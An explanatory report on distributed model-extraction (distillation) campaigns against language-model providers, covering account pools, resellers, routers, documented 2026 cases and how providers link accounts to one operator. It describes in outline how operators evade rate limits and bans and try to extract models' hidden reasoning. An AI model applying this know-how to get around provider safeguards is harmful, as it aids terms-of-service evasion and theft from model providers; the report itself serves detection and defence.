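# Model extraction campaigns spread over many accounts, and how providers link the accounts

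## Why watching accounts one at a time misses a distributed campaign

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model without seeing its inner workings, by sending it questions and training a second model on the answers. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the training step is usually called distillation. Since early 2025, American AI companies, and later the US government, have accused several Chinese AI companies of distilling American models without permission. They say the accused companies spread their questions over thousands of accounts so that no single account looks unusual. To find such an operation, the company under attack has to work out which accounts are controlled by the same customer.

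### Accounts, APIs and distillation

A provider is a company that offers a model to customers. Customers reach the model mainly through a website or app, where people type prompts, or through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format that programs use to send a prompt over the internet and receive the model's response. A prompt and its response make up one exchange. Customers first open an account, a record that ties their requests to a login or secret key, some contact details and usually a means of payment. Providers bill and ban accounts, but they mostly have to infer who is behind them.

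The open interface that customers need also exposes the model. Zhao et al. (2025) explain in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that anyone who can query a model can collect its responses and use them to build a substitute that closely replicates it.

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. But most providers' terms of service forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing products, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls distillation that breaks these rules "adversarial distillation", and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a "distillation attack". This report uses the neutral term "extraction campaign"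 for an organised effort to collect a model's outputs against the provider's terms, usually for distillation. The operator is the person or organisation that controls a set of accounts, even if the accounts are under different names.

A campaign needs volume because the copy learns from examples, and a small set of examples covers few situations. According to Anthropic, harvesters want high-quality responses to train on directly. They also want tens of thousands of different tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and adjusts according to the score each attempt earns. The three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 totaled more than 16 million exchanges.

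### What a provider can see in one account

The simplest control is a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account may send per minute or per day. A volume threshold covers a longer period and flags an account once its total passes a set figure. A provider can also score the content of an account's query history. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that work alongside human reviewers. These classifiers are versions of Claude prompted or trained to detect specific policy violations.

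NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory published that September, recommends more checks of this type. It advises providers to compare what an account uses with what its subscription costs, notice new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and look for individual subscriptions with the throughput of a large firm.

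Such checks do catch a harvester who makes no effort to spread out the requests. In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security team noticed accounts, possibly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek, pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. The Decoder reports that Microsoft and OpenAI blocked the accounts.

A per-account request threshold has to be higher than the usage of the busiest honest customers, or the provider ends up banning the people who pay it most. A software firm that runs coding agents all day may send thousands of requests. A harvester can avoid the threshold by keeping each of its accounts below that level.

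Reading the content of a single account doesn't reveal the campaign either. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt from a real campaign, which tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business might send that, so a reviewer who read only one account's history would have seen an ordinary customer interested in data analysis. Anthropic recognised it as harvesting because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

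### How many accounts a campaign needs

Suppose an operator wants Q exchanges within T days and keeps each account to q exchanges a day, a figure low enough to attract no attention. Each account then yields qT exchanges over the campaign, so the number of accounts is

N = Q / (qT).

An operator who sends 100 exchanges a day from each account needs 2,000 accounts to collect ten million exchanges in 50 days (10,000,000 / (100 × 50)). If the provider tightens its threshold and forces the operator down to 50 a day per account, the operator needs 4,000. A stricter limit raises the campaign's cost only in proportion and never makes it impossible, but it immediately restricts honest heavy users.

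Bans raise the total number of accounts a campaign uses. If an account survives only L days on average, with L shorter than T, the operator still needs N accounts active at any moment but uses Q / (qL) in all. With L at 10 days, the campaign above uses 10,000 accounts. At an invented price of $10 each, accounts cost the operator a fifth of a cent per exchange without bans and one cent with them.

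Reported campaigns show how low q can be. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges came through about 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account over the account's whole life. Such averages can hide a few very busy accounts among many quiet ones, so they don't prove that every account stayed under a threshold. In a July 2026 case, OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users over two days that fitted one extraction pattern, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. That is an average of two prompts per user per day, which is lower than any usable rate limit.

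### Why sign-up checks don't settle it

All of this assumes that the operator can get the accounts. Computer scientists have long asked whether a system can stop one party from posing as many, and the standard treatment is *The Sybil Attack*, a short 2002 paper by John Douceur, then at Microsoft Research. It discusses peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store data or do calculations for one another and guard against cheats by giving the same job to several machines. This safeguard fails if those machines are actually one machine using several names. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack, and the term is still used.

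Douceur's paper distinguishes entities, the real parties, from identities, the names they present. Someone across a network sees only the identities. Douceur argues that without a trusted authority to vouch for them, two identities can directly prove they belong to different parties only by doing something a single party could not, such as solving two hard computational puzzles in the time one machine needs for one.

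A test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it ρ times and hold ρ identities. The attacker is held to ρ identities only if the system tests everyone at the same time. If it tests newcomers as they arrive, the attacker can reuse the same resources to pass under any number of names. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't help, because a large or rich enough group of attackers can vouch for any number of fake identities. Douceur concludes that in a large system without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under assumptions that no one could meet in practice.

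Unlike a peer-to-peer network, an AI provider is a central party that decides who gets in and could in principle ask every customer for a passport, so the theorem doesn't make providers helpless. But it does show that a sign-up check must either rely on an authority that guarantees one account per person or impose a real burden for every additional account.

The common checks do little to show that each account belongs to a different person. A provider that asks for an email address, phone number or payment card relies on the mail host, phone company or bank, none of which promises to give each person only one. People have several email addresses for innocent reasons, and a business may hold hundreds of cards. Douceur warned about relying on such "implicit" authorities, because a change made elsewhere for unrelated reasons can undermine them. His example was a storage system that identified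 machines partly by their internet addresses, just as a proposed privacy feature was about to make new addresses easy to get.

Sending a code to a phone at sign-up adds a cost for each account only if the provider remembers the number and refuses it later. Otherwise, as with Douceur's puzzle, the operator can use the same phone again for the next account. OpenAI appears to have moved toward remembering what accounts share. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that around 2 November 2026 OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts could use one device or one payment card. If the limit is three accounts per card (again an invented figure), the 2,000-account campaign needs 667 cards. Getting them would be an inconvenience and an expense for the operator, but would hardly stop a company with a training budget.

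Full identification would work better. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* cites Douceur for the claim that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but notes that he offers no way to ensure each party gets only one certificate. In practice, that requires a manual or in-person check, which is slow and costly at scale. The certifying authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Even a perfect check would not stop a real person from opening an account and handing it over to someone else.

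Sign-up checks therefore determine how hard it is to create a Sybil account, meaning one of many accounts that pose as separate customers but have one operator. Once accounts pass those checks, the provider must work out from what it can observe which of them share an operator.

### An early attempt to score users jointly

Researchers recognized the problem of colluding users well before anyone was distilling chatbots at scale. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) designed a monitor for machine learning as a service (MLaaS), in which companies rent out models by the query. They knew of no earlier work that estimated how much of a model an adversary had already extracted. Their monitor estimated this both for single users and for groups that might be colluding.

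They worked with decision trees, models that sort a case into a category through a series of yes-or-no questions, each path ending in a "leaf". In one version the monitor plays the thief. It takes everything a user has asked and received, trains its own tree on that, and tests how well this tree sorts a set of known cases. The measure is information gain, the drop in uncertainty about the cases' categories once the tree has sorted them. The user's score is

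extraction status = 100 × (information gain of the user's tree) / (information gain of the real model),

and the model's owner gets a warning when the score passes a threshold. A second version skips the training. For each leaf, it records the range of inputs the user has explored and estimates how much of the model's territory those ranges cover.

To detect collusion, the monitor pools the queries of k users and scores them as if they came from one. Checking every group is impractical, since 10,000 users contain more than 800 quadrillion possible groups of five. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore used a greedy search that starts with the most knowledgeable user and keeps adding whoever raises the joint score most. They tested it with ten simulated attackers on decision trees hosted by BigML, a commercial service. In one test, after 1,000 queries from each attacker, the score was 28% for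 a single user, 51% for three together and 69% for five. An owner who set the warning threshold at 60% and scored users individually would have received no warning.

The result is real, but it measures users' joint knowledge rather than collusion. The shortcut always returns the k users who would know most if they pooled what they learned, whether or not they have any connection. All ten users in the collusion test were attackers, so the test can't show how often the monitor would flag honest strangers whose queries happened to complement each other. On a busy service, with k large enough, some group of strangers would presumably always trigger the alarm. A decision tree also has a finite set of leaves to cover, and nobody has an equivalent list for a large language model. The paper left neural networks to future work.

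Looking beyond individual accounts has since become normal practice. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) treats protecting individual requests and investigating coordinated campaigns as separate jobs.

### Same operator, harvesting, which company

Kesarwani and colleagues left open only one of several questions a provider may want to answer, and public discussion often conflates them. When a provider announces that company X has harvested its model through thousands of accounts, it is inferring that the accounts share an operator, that the operator is harvesting outputs for training, and that the operator is, or works for, company X.

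Whether accounts share an operator, whether they are harvesting, and who the operator is are separate questions. A reseller, a business that sells access to a model through accounts it holds, may run thousands of accounts for customers who only want help with their homework. Those accounts share an operator, but little or none of their traffic may be harvesting. Anthropic found one proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A lone researcher can also harvest from a single account, which leaves the provider nothing to link. And a provider may be certain that a group of accounts is harvesting for one operator without knowing who the operator is.

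Linking accounts, recognising harvesting and identifying the company responsible also rely on different evidence. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic linked accounts by their identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It recognised harvesting in general by large volumes of prompts concentrated in a few areas, repetitive structure and content of obvious value for training. To identify companies, it used network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other firms had seen on their own platforms. Evidence for one of these may not settle the others. A shared payment card, for example, doesn't show whether the accounts are collecting training data.

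OpenAI's July case shows that a provider can find evidence of harvesting before it knows whether the accounts are related or who runs them. By 28 July, the number of users showing a suspicious extraction pattern had reached 15,000, but OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Several operators could have found the same technique, and outside researchers reported a similar weakness to the company in August. OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster", not all 15,000 users, to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution.

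Uncertainty also compounds with each inference. Suppose a provider is 90% sure that a set of accounts has one operator, 90% sure, if so, that the operator is harvesting, and 90% sure, if both are true, which company it is. The provider is then about 73% sure of all three. Often it doesn't need to establish all three. It can ban the accounts without identifying the operator if it has good grounds for thinking that they break its terms. A public accusation or government sanction against a company does require identifying the operator.

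## How requests are spread over accounts, resellers and routers

A company that wants ten million exchanges can buy access from businesses that already hold accounts in bulk, instead of opening thousands of accounts itself. Many customers of those businesses have no interest in training a model, and their requests reach the provider through the same accounts as the company's.

### One request, out and back

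Suppose a company wants to train its model on a rival's answers to coding problems. Its harvesting program inserts a task from a list into a prompt template (a fixed text with slots) and sends the result. In the campaigns that NSA, CISA and FBI describe, the request may go first to a router, which is software or a service that decides which account, provider or cloud platform each request goes through. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an article on the agencies' advisory, reports that the accused companies ran central routing systems covering many models and providers, and chose routes partly by price. Because all this happens before the request reaches the provider, the provider sees neither the task list nor the other requests leaving the program at the same moment.

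The router may pick a transfer station (中转站), as the grey market calls a reseller's proxy. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) gives the fullest public description of the trade. A station is an overseas server that forwards a customer's request to the provider as if it had started there, then passes the response back. Customers usually pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The station replaces the customer's credentials with those of an account in its account pool, the stock of accounts over which it spreads requests. According to Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the software obscures the traffic, rotates the real credentials, handles billing, picks the model and puts prompts into a standard form.

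When the request arrives, the provider sees which account the credentials belong to and can look up that account's sign-up and payment records. It also sees the time, the model requested, the full prompt and the network address of the last machine on the route, which belongs to the station or to another proxy. It doesn't see the customer's address or the payment in yuan, and it can't tell from a single request whether the account serves one person or five hundred.

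An intermediary can freely replace credentials and addresses, but the prompt is much harder to hide because the model has to read it to answer. A station could reword prompts, and putting them into a standard form may remove small differences, but a harvester who wants answers to particular tasks needs those tasks to arrive more or less intact.

The response travels back the same way. The provider records its length and charges the pool account. The station deducts the price from the customer's balance and can keep a copy of the whole exchange. The harvesting program saves the response with its task as a training example. The provider can't observe that step, so it must infer harvesting from the requests.

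Transfer stations are only one of the pathways in public reports, and the provider's view differs for each.

| Pathway | Who holds the customer's sign-up and payment records | What the provider sees of the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Own account with the provider | The provider | Sign-up details, payment, network address, prompts |
| Shared subscription | The provider, but only for the buyer | The buyer's details, with several people's activity |
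| Third-party cloud platform | The cloud company | Whatever the cloud company passes on |
| Aggregator | The aggregator | The aggregator's account, plus any user details it passes on |
| Transfer station | The station | A pool account, whose details may be false or someone else's |

Cloud companies such as Amazon rent out other firms' models alongside their own servers. An aggregator offers many providers' models through one interface, often legitimately. The agencies describe some aggregators that automatically obscure user metadata, which is the information sent with a request apart from its text, such as the user's network address. Even an honest aggregator can hide a customer's address. If it forwards requests from its own servers, the provider sees the aggregator's address unless the aggregator passes the original along. SecureWorld also lists automated metadata removal among the accused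 companies' own techniques, so a request may carry little metadata by the time it reaches an aggregator.

Routing requests through third parties can fail to hide who sent them. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI said an internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. OpenAI had evidently found something that still linked the accounts to those employees.

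### Where the accounts come from

The origin of an account determines what the provider's records show about it. A flat-rate subscription can often be traced to a real buyer. Providers sell these monthly plans to individuals but charge API customers by the token, a small unit of text. A subscriber who uses the whole allowance gets far more than the same money would buy by the token. Qian reports that resellers exploit this price difference by dividing one $200-a-month plan among several customers and giving each an hourly allowance.

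The NSA, CISA and FBI say the accused AI companies have done much the same for their own staff, buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. According to SecureWorld, the agencies' advisory singles out StepFun, a Chinese developer, for pooling employee accounts and balancing sessions among them. If those accounts carry employees' real names, every identity in the pool is genuine even though one operator runs them all. The provider can sometimes see the sharing, however. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* mentions single accounts used across many addresses.

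Free credits are another source. Qian describes resellers who register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 that Anthropic gives new API customers. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), based on research for Okta, a company that sells login security, describes larger credits. One reseller was hoarding $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud service and using them to sell access to Claude models. A configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 users. Another reseller attributed its prices to start-up credits, which run up to $350,000 from Google and $100,000 from Anthropic. One successful application for the full Anthropic amount is worth as much as 20,000 of the $5 credits, which can justify considerable effort to look like a start-up.

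Anthropic said in February 2026 that fraudsters most often set up accounts through its educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and that it had strengthened verification for all three.

A wave of OpenAI bans in November 2026 gives a rough picture of what else circulates. 机器之心 collected complaints on the day, and the accounts that came up most often included:

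- accounts whose owners had sold or split up their free API credits
- shared seats in team plans
- subscriptions that someone had converted into API access for other people
- student accounts
- accounts from countries where subscriptions cost less, such as Turkey, the Philippines and Egypt.

These are users' own reports, and OpenAI had given no public reason for the bans. Some people who said they had never shared or resold anything also lost their accounts, so the list is better evidence of what people trade than of what OpenAI was looking for.

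Some accounts in a pool are stolen. Criminals take API keys from infected computers, carelessly published code and poisoned software packages. Unit 42 has handled cases in which thieves added an exposed key to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before the victim stopped them. Qian mentions that resellers also buy accounts with stolen credit cards, but couldn't establish what share these make up. Stolen keys complicate a provider's attempts to link accounts, because each account has an honest owner with a normal history, whose requests may continue alongside the thief's. Banning the account also cuts off the owner.

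Automated sign-ups supply the cheaper accounts. Kirk reports that Okta logged more than 105,000 attempts in one month to sign up for free trials at an AI video company, all from 251 network addresses, or about 420 attempts per address. The figure counts attempts rather than working accounts, and a video service isn't a chatbot provider, but it shows that some account farmers make little effort to disguise themselves.

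Accounts that pass an identity check are among the most expensive. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking selected users for a government ID and a live selfie. Qian, drawing on informal conversations and desk research, writes that agents recruit people in lower-income countries to complete such checks in person for accounts that others will use.

Few resellers do all of this themselves. According to Qian, the trade has separate specialists for accounts, phone numbers, payment cards and network proxies, and most of them never deal directly with the others. This division of labour makes accounts harder to link correctly, because competing pools may buy from the same merchant and a single pool may use several. Two accounts with matching sign-up traces may therefore share only a supplier, and a provider that linked them would wrongly treat two operators as one.

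### How a pool keeps running

Anthropic uses the name "hydra cluster" for networks of fraudulent accounts that spread traffic over its API and third-party cloud platforms. These networks are so broad that they have no single point of failure. One of them managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. The three campaigns that Anthropic reported at the same time used about 24,000 accounts in total. Anthropic didn't say how far the two sets of accounts overlap, or how many of the 20,000 accounts carried distillation traffic.

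Account pools use load balancing, as every large website does, to spread work so that no one machine or account gets too much of it. This keeps each account below its rate limit and lets the pool handle far more requests than one account could. It also hides volume, but a reseller that wasn't trying to hide anything would still need it, so evenly spread traffic isn't by itself evidence of concealment.

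Rotating accounts can raise customers' bills. A model doesn't remember earlier requests, so in a long coding session the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time. Providers can store the part they have already processed and charge much less when it is sent again, which is called caching. Qian explains that a station that rotates accounts frequently disrupts caching, so the customer pays full price for the repeated text. Rotation should also leave a trace. If one account sends the first six turns of a conversation and another sends the same six turns plus a seventh, the provider has records of the same session under two accounts.

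When the provider bans an account, the pool replaces it. Qian says the supply chain can set up a whole new proxy within hours. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resale services and found that 11 ran on open-source redistribution systems, mainly one package and its derivative. That package manages keys, routes requests and automatically retries failed ones, so a customer may notice a ban only as a slightly slower response.

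Unit 42 traced massive numbers of malicious requests to domains that hosted one of these packages, so the shared software can help providers recognise a transfer station. But stations with different owners run the same code, and any quirks it leaves in their traffic will tend to make them look alike when providers try to link accounts.

In failover, the router moves a request to another pathway rather than another account, for example from the provider's own API to a cloud platform or an aggregator. CyberInsider, which also covered the advisory, reports that operators automated this switch for when a provider blocked one path. The blocking provider sees the traffic stop but can't tell from its own records whether the harvester has given up or is now collecting the same model's outputs through a cloud company. NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and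 aggregators compare activity with one another.

The agencies advise providers to alter their responses to suspected distillers so that the outputs are less useful, and report that the accused companies already run quality checks to detect such defences. A failed check could presumably lead a company to switch pathways, as a ban does.

### Mixing with other people's traffic

Anthropic says the 20,000-account network mixed in other customers' requests to make detection harder. That may have been the intent, but a station also mixes requests without planning to if it sends each one to whichever account has spare capacity, because this spreads every customer's requests across all the station's accounts.

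Suppose a reseller has a pool of 20,000 accounts, each sending 100 requests a day, and a harvester buys 5% of the total. The harvester then gets 100,000 requests a day, or ten million in 100 days. If the reseller assigns requests to accounts at random, a typical account carries about five harvesting requests a day and 95 from people fixing code or translating emails. No group of accounts within the pool belongs to the harvester, so a provider that correctly links all 20,000 has found the reseller but still has to find the harvester among the reseller's customers.

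Real proportions could be more lopsided than this. Unit 42 says transfer stations can generate tens of millions of API calls a day. At that rate, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's three reported campaigns would be less than a day's traffic.

### Why the market exists without extraction

Much of the other traffic comes from people who want to use the models but can't buy access normally. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI's API isn't directly available in China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic doesn't sell to customers in China, and Qian reports that since September 2025 it has also refused any entity more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. This closed a route through foreign subsidiaries. The resale is also illegal under Chinese rules, which require a government filing and a security assessment for AI services, but small stations mostly go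 unpunished.

Low prices also attract customers, and might draw even people who could get an official account. Stations commonly charge 1 yuan for tokens that officially cost $1, a discount of about 86% at roughly seven yuan to the dollar. Kirk found similar offers, sometimes 70% to 90% off standard subscriptions.

Qian lists the stations' customers as individual developers, professors, students, hobbyists, firms that route internal work through a station, makers of apps with a built-in US model, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale. According to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, stations aim to give start-ups and other professional users steadier access. People can also buy an account on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes an April 2026 report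 in which a House committee described top listings there with 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases.

The committee also named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Peking University and Tsinghua University as customers of relay operators. This is weak evidence of extraction. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent develop AI models, but engineers at AI companies also want help with their code. NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax, one of the firms they accuse of distillation, used Anthropic's coding tool for internal software development. Such a company may send both extraction and coding requests, perhaps through the same reseller.

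### How large the market is

The size of the market is uncertain. The available figures measure different things, and several come from companies that sell protection against the problem.

*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a figure of "over 10,800" in its summary, so the two numbers presumably measure different things. The House committee found that people had copied and modified two public repositories of relay software about 11,000 times, but anyone can copy code without running it. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* relies on one occupant of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district, who said six of the building's roughly 30 tenants resold tokens. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) also describes about six such tenants in Haidian, and says resellers like these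 advertise openly and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 proxy services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency. The company, which traces cryptocurrency payments, also saw payments from suspected Chinese-linked wallets rise in the days after new US models came out. Harvesters rushing to query a new model would produce that pattern, but so would thousands of programmers trying it out, and Chainalysis acknowledges that its data can't confirm the cause.

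The most careful measurements come from Zhang and colleagues, who studied what they call shadow APIs. They counted a service only if it sold access to proprietary models on its own credentials, got around regional restrictions and did not document where it sent requests. They started from 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of these, 92 used language-model APIs, including 21 that called at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that used the shadow APIs' addresses, collected any new addresses from those projects, and repeated the search until they found no more.

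They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which were peer-reviewed conference or journal papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, only one service had a valid Chinese corporate registration, and four had closed by the time of writing. A search that starts from academic code will miss services that researchers don't use, so the total number of services can't be estimated from these 17. But the study does show that many academics use unofficial resellers to run experiments. Their traffic may be hard to distinguish from harvesting, since a benchmark can also consist of thousands of similar prompts sent by a program.

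### What customers get, and what resellers keep

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether customers received the model they paid for. They tested 24 endpoints (a model as offered by a particular service) from three of the services, with a fingerprinting method that identifies a model by how it answers selected questions. Eleven failed and three more deviated substantially. On a medical exam benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the three services. Qian cites this work as an audit of all 17 services, but the behavioural tests covered only three. A fingerprint match is also evidence, but not proof, of which model is answering.

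Substitution helps explain the low prices, since a station can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. A harvester that buys "Claude" outputs from a dishonest station may therefore train its model on a much weaker model's answers, so it has a reason to check quality even if no provider tampers with responses.

Chinese developers call the business model "one fish, three meals". According to Qian, resellers earn from the markup on cheaply acquired access, from swapping models and inflating token counts, and from the logs. A station can store every prompt and response that passes through it, and a coding agent's records contain long chains of work on real problems, including results that a human has checked. Several developers have said that resale is mainly a way to attract customers and that the real profit comes from the logs.

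*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* points out that Qian's report rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Qian also describes systematic log sales as unverified, though datasets of Claude outputs with no clear origin do circulate openly. If the developers are right, a reseller can assemble training data without sending any prompts designed to harvest it, and the provider's records would show only requests from real customers doing their work.

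## Documented campaigns and what tied their accounts together

Almost all public information about extraction campaigns comes from the companies that say they were targeted. These providers have published counts of accounts and exchanges, and short descriptions of how they detected each campaign, but not the underlying logs. The cases still show which linking signals (observable features that suggest accounts share an operator) providers rely on, and how a provider attributes a cluster (a group of accounts it has judged to belong together) to a particular company.

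### Anthropic's first three cases

Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, or less than 1% of the total.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but Anthropic described the links between its accounts in the most detail. Anthropic interpreted their matching patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing as signs of load balancing. Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step, which produces examples for teaching another model to reason. Others asked Claude to grade responses against a rubric, or to rewrite politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, so that they would pass censorship. Anthropic attributed the campaign to DeepSeek using request metadata, which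 it says led to specific researchers at the company. The account links and prompts alone don't prove that DeepSeek was the operator.

Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, on several access pathways. Anthropic says this variety made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation, presumably because different types of account leave different sign-up and payment records. It didn't say what eventually linked the accounts, but it did say that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That match may have linked the accounts to each other as well as to Moonshot, because two accounts that lead to the same company's staff are connected even if their other records differ.

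Moonshot's accounts were also much more active than the overall average of about 670 exchanges per account. "Hundreds" means fewer than a thousand accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. The other 23,000 or so accounts, which DeepSeek and MiniMax used, then averaged about 570.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of the campaign's traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic identified MiniMax through request metadata and "infrastructure indicators", and checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap.

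If many accounts moved together, the 24-hour switch is good evidence of central control, but much weaker evidence of who was in control. Programmers also rush to try new models, and a reseller that changes one default setting can move all its customers at once.

Anthropic claimed high confidence in all three attributions. It didn't publish the metadata, the network addresses or the dates of the campaigns, and it gave no separate account totals for DeepSeek and MiniMax.

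### The larger campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers later campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Some were far larger than any in the February announcement.

The largest campaign was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between tags before answering. The requests came through two main account pools. The first held nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which pass traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, a phone maker that develops its own models.

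This sharing complicates the figures for each company. A provider that linked accounts by sign-up records alone would have grouped accounts that served at least three developers and credited all their traffic to one of them. Anthropic must have divided the traffic by something in the requests. The fixed instruction would be an obvious choice, but Anthropic hasn't described its method.

In June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Risky Business' newsletter article *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The September exchange total is about five times as large and covers a partly overlapping period. Later traffic could explain much of the increase, since the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The account totals are harder to compare because Anthropic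 didn't give the size of the second pool.

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used a different method in the summer, silently forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and passing off Claude's responses as the work of their own models. They also collected exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through a proxy network of 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. DeepSeek's daily average in those two weeks was nearly six times the total Anthropic had reported for it in February.

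Relayed requests are hard to recognise as harvesting because real people wrote them for real purposes. One came from an engineer who was building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company and thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. A search for repeated prompts would miss such a request. The companies' later attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning from the saved exchanges should have left a more regular pattern.

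Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, used far fewer accounts, rotating through 273 over ten days to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through Zhipu's "cleaner" over ten days in June. In this step, Claude tidied captured reasoning for use as training data.

Xiaomi saved conversations and coding sessions between its customers and its own models, then replayed them through Claude. It sent more than 400,000 requests from more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days in March and April. Most of the requests came just as Xiaomi's free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to collect material to replay.

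In the remaining two cases there may be no harvesting accounts to link. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax, according to Anthropic, set up its own proxy service through a shell company that doesn't disclose its link to MiniMax. As evidence that the service exists to harvest exchanges, Anthropic points out that it sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and no Chinese ones, including MiniMax's. This is weak evidence by itself, because any reseller with customers in China might well offer the same models. Anthropic didn't publish its grounds for saying that MiniMax owns the company.

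SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs, so the requests contained direct evidence of what a provider normally has to infer. Similar evidence may explain how Anthropic knows that DeepSeek tagged its customers by the coding tool they used, since DeepSeek would have done that tagging on its own systems.

Anthropic published fewer technical details about the distillation campaigns than about other abuse in the same report. For a network of fake dating apps, it listed domains, a network address and app package names that outsiders can check. It published no such list for the distillation campaigns.

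### OpenAI's July case and the limits of volume

The campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September 2026 involved far fewer requests. Johnson reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity at the start of July. The activity grew to 16,000 prompts over 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation on 28 July. The operators were trying to make the model repeat its reasoning in readable form, because OpenAI had given it to them only in encrypted form.

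*OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) describes the 16,000 prompts as extraction requests. These are attempts, and the number that worked may be much smaller. Anthropic saw one developer send more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the developer then used the techniques that had worked in a larger campaign. Thousands of attempts can therefore be a test before a larger campaign, although nothing public shows that this happened in OpenAI's case.

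The published counts allow a rough comparison of OpenAI's case with the others:

| Case | Requests counted | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | 1 day | about 850 |
| Zhipu's cleaner | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Alibaba, as reported in June | 28.8 million | more than 25,000 | 45 days | about 26 |
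| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
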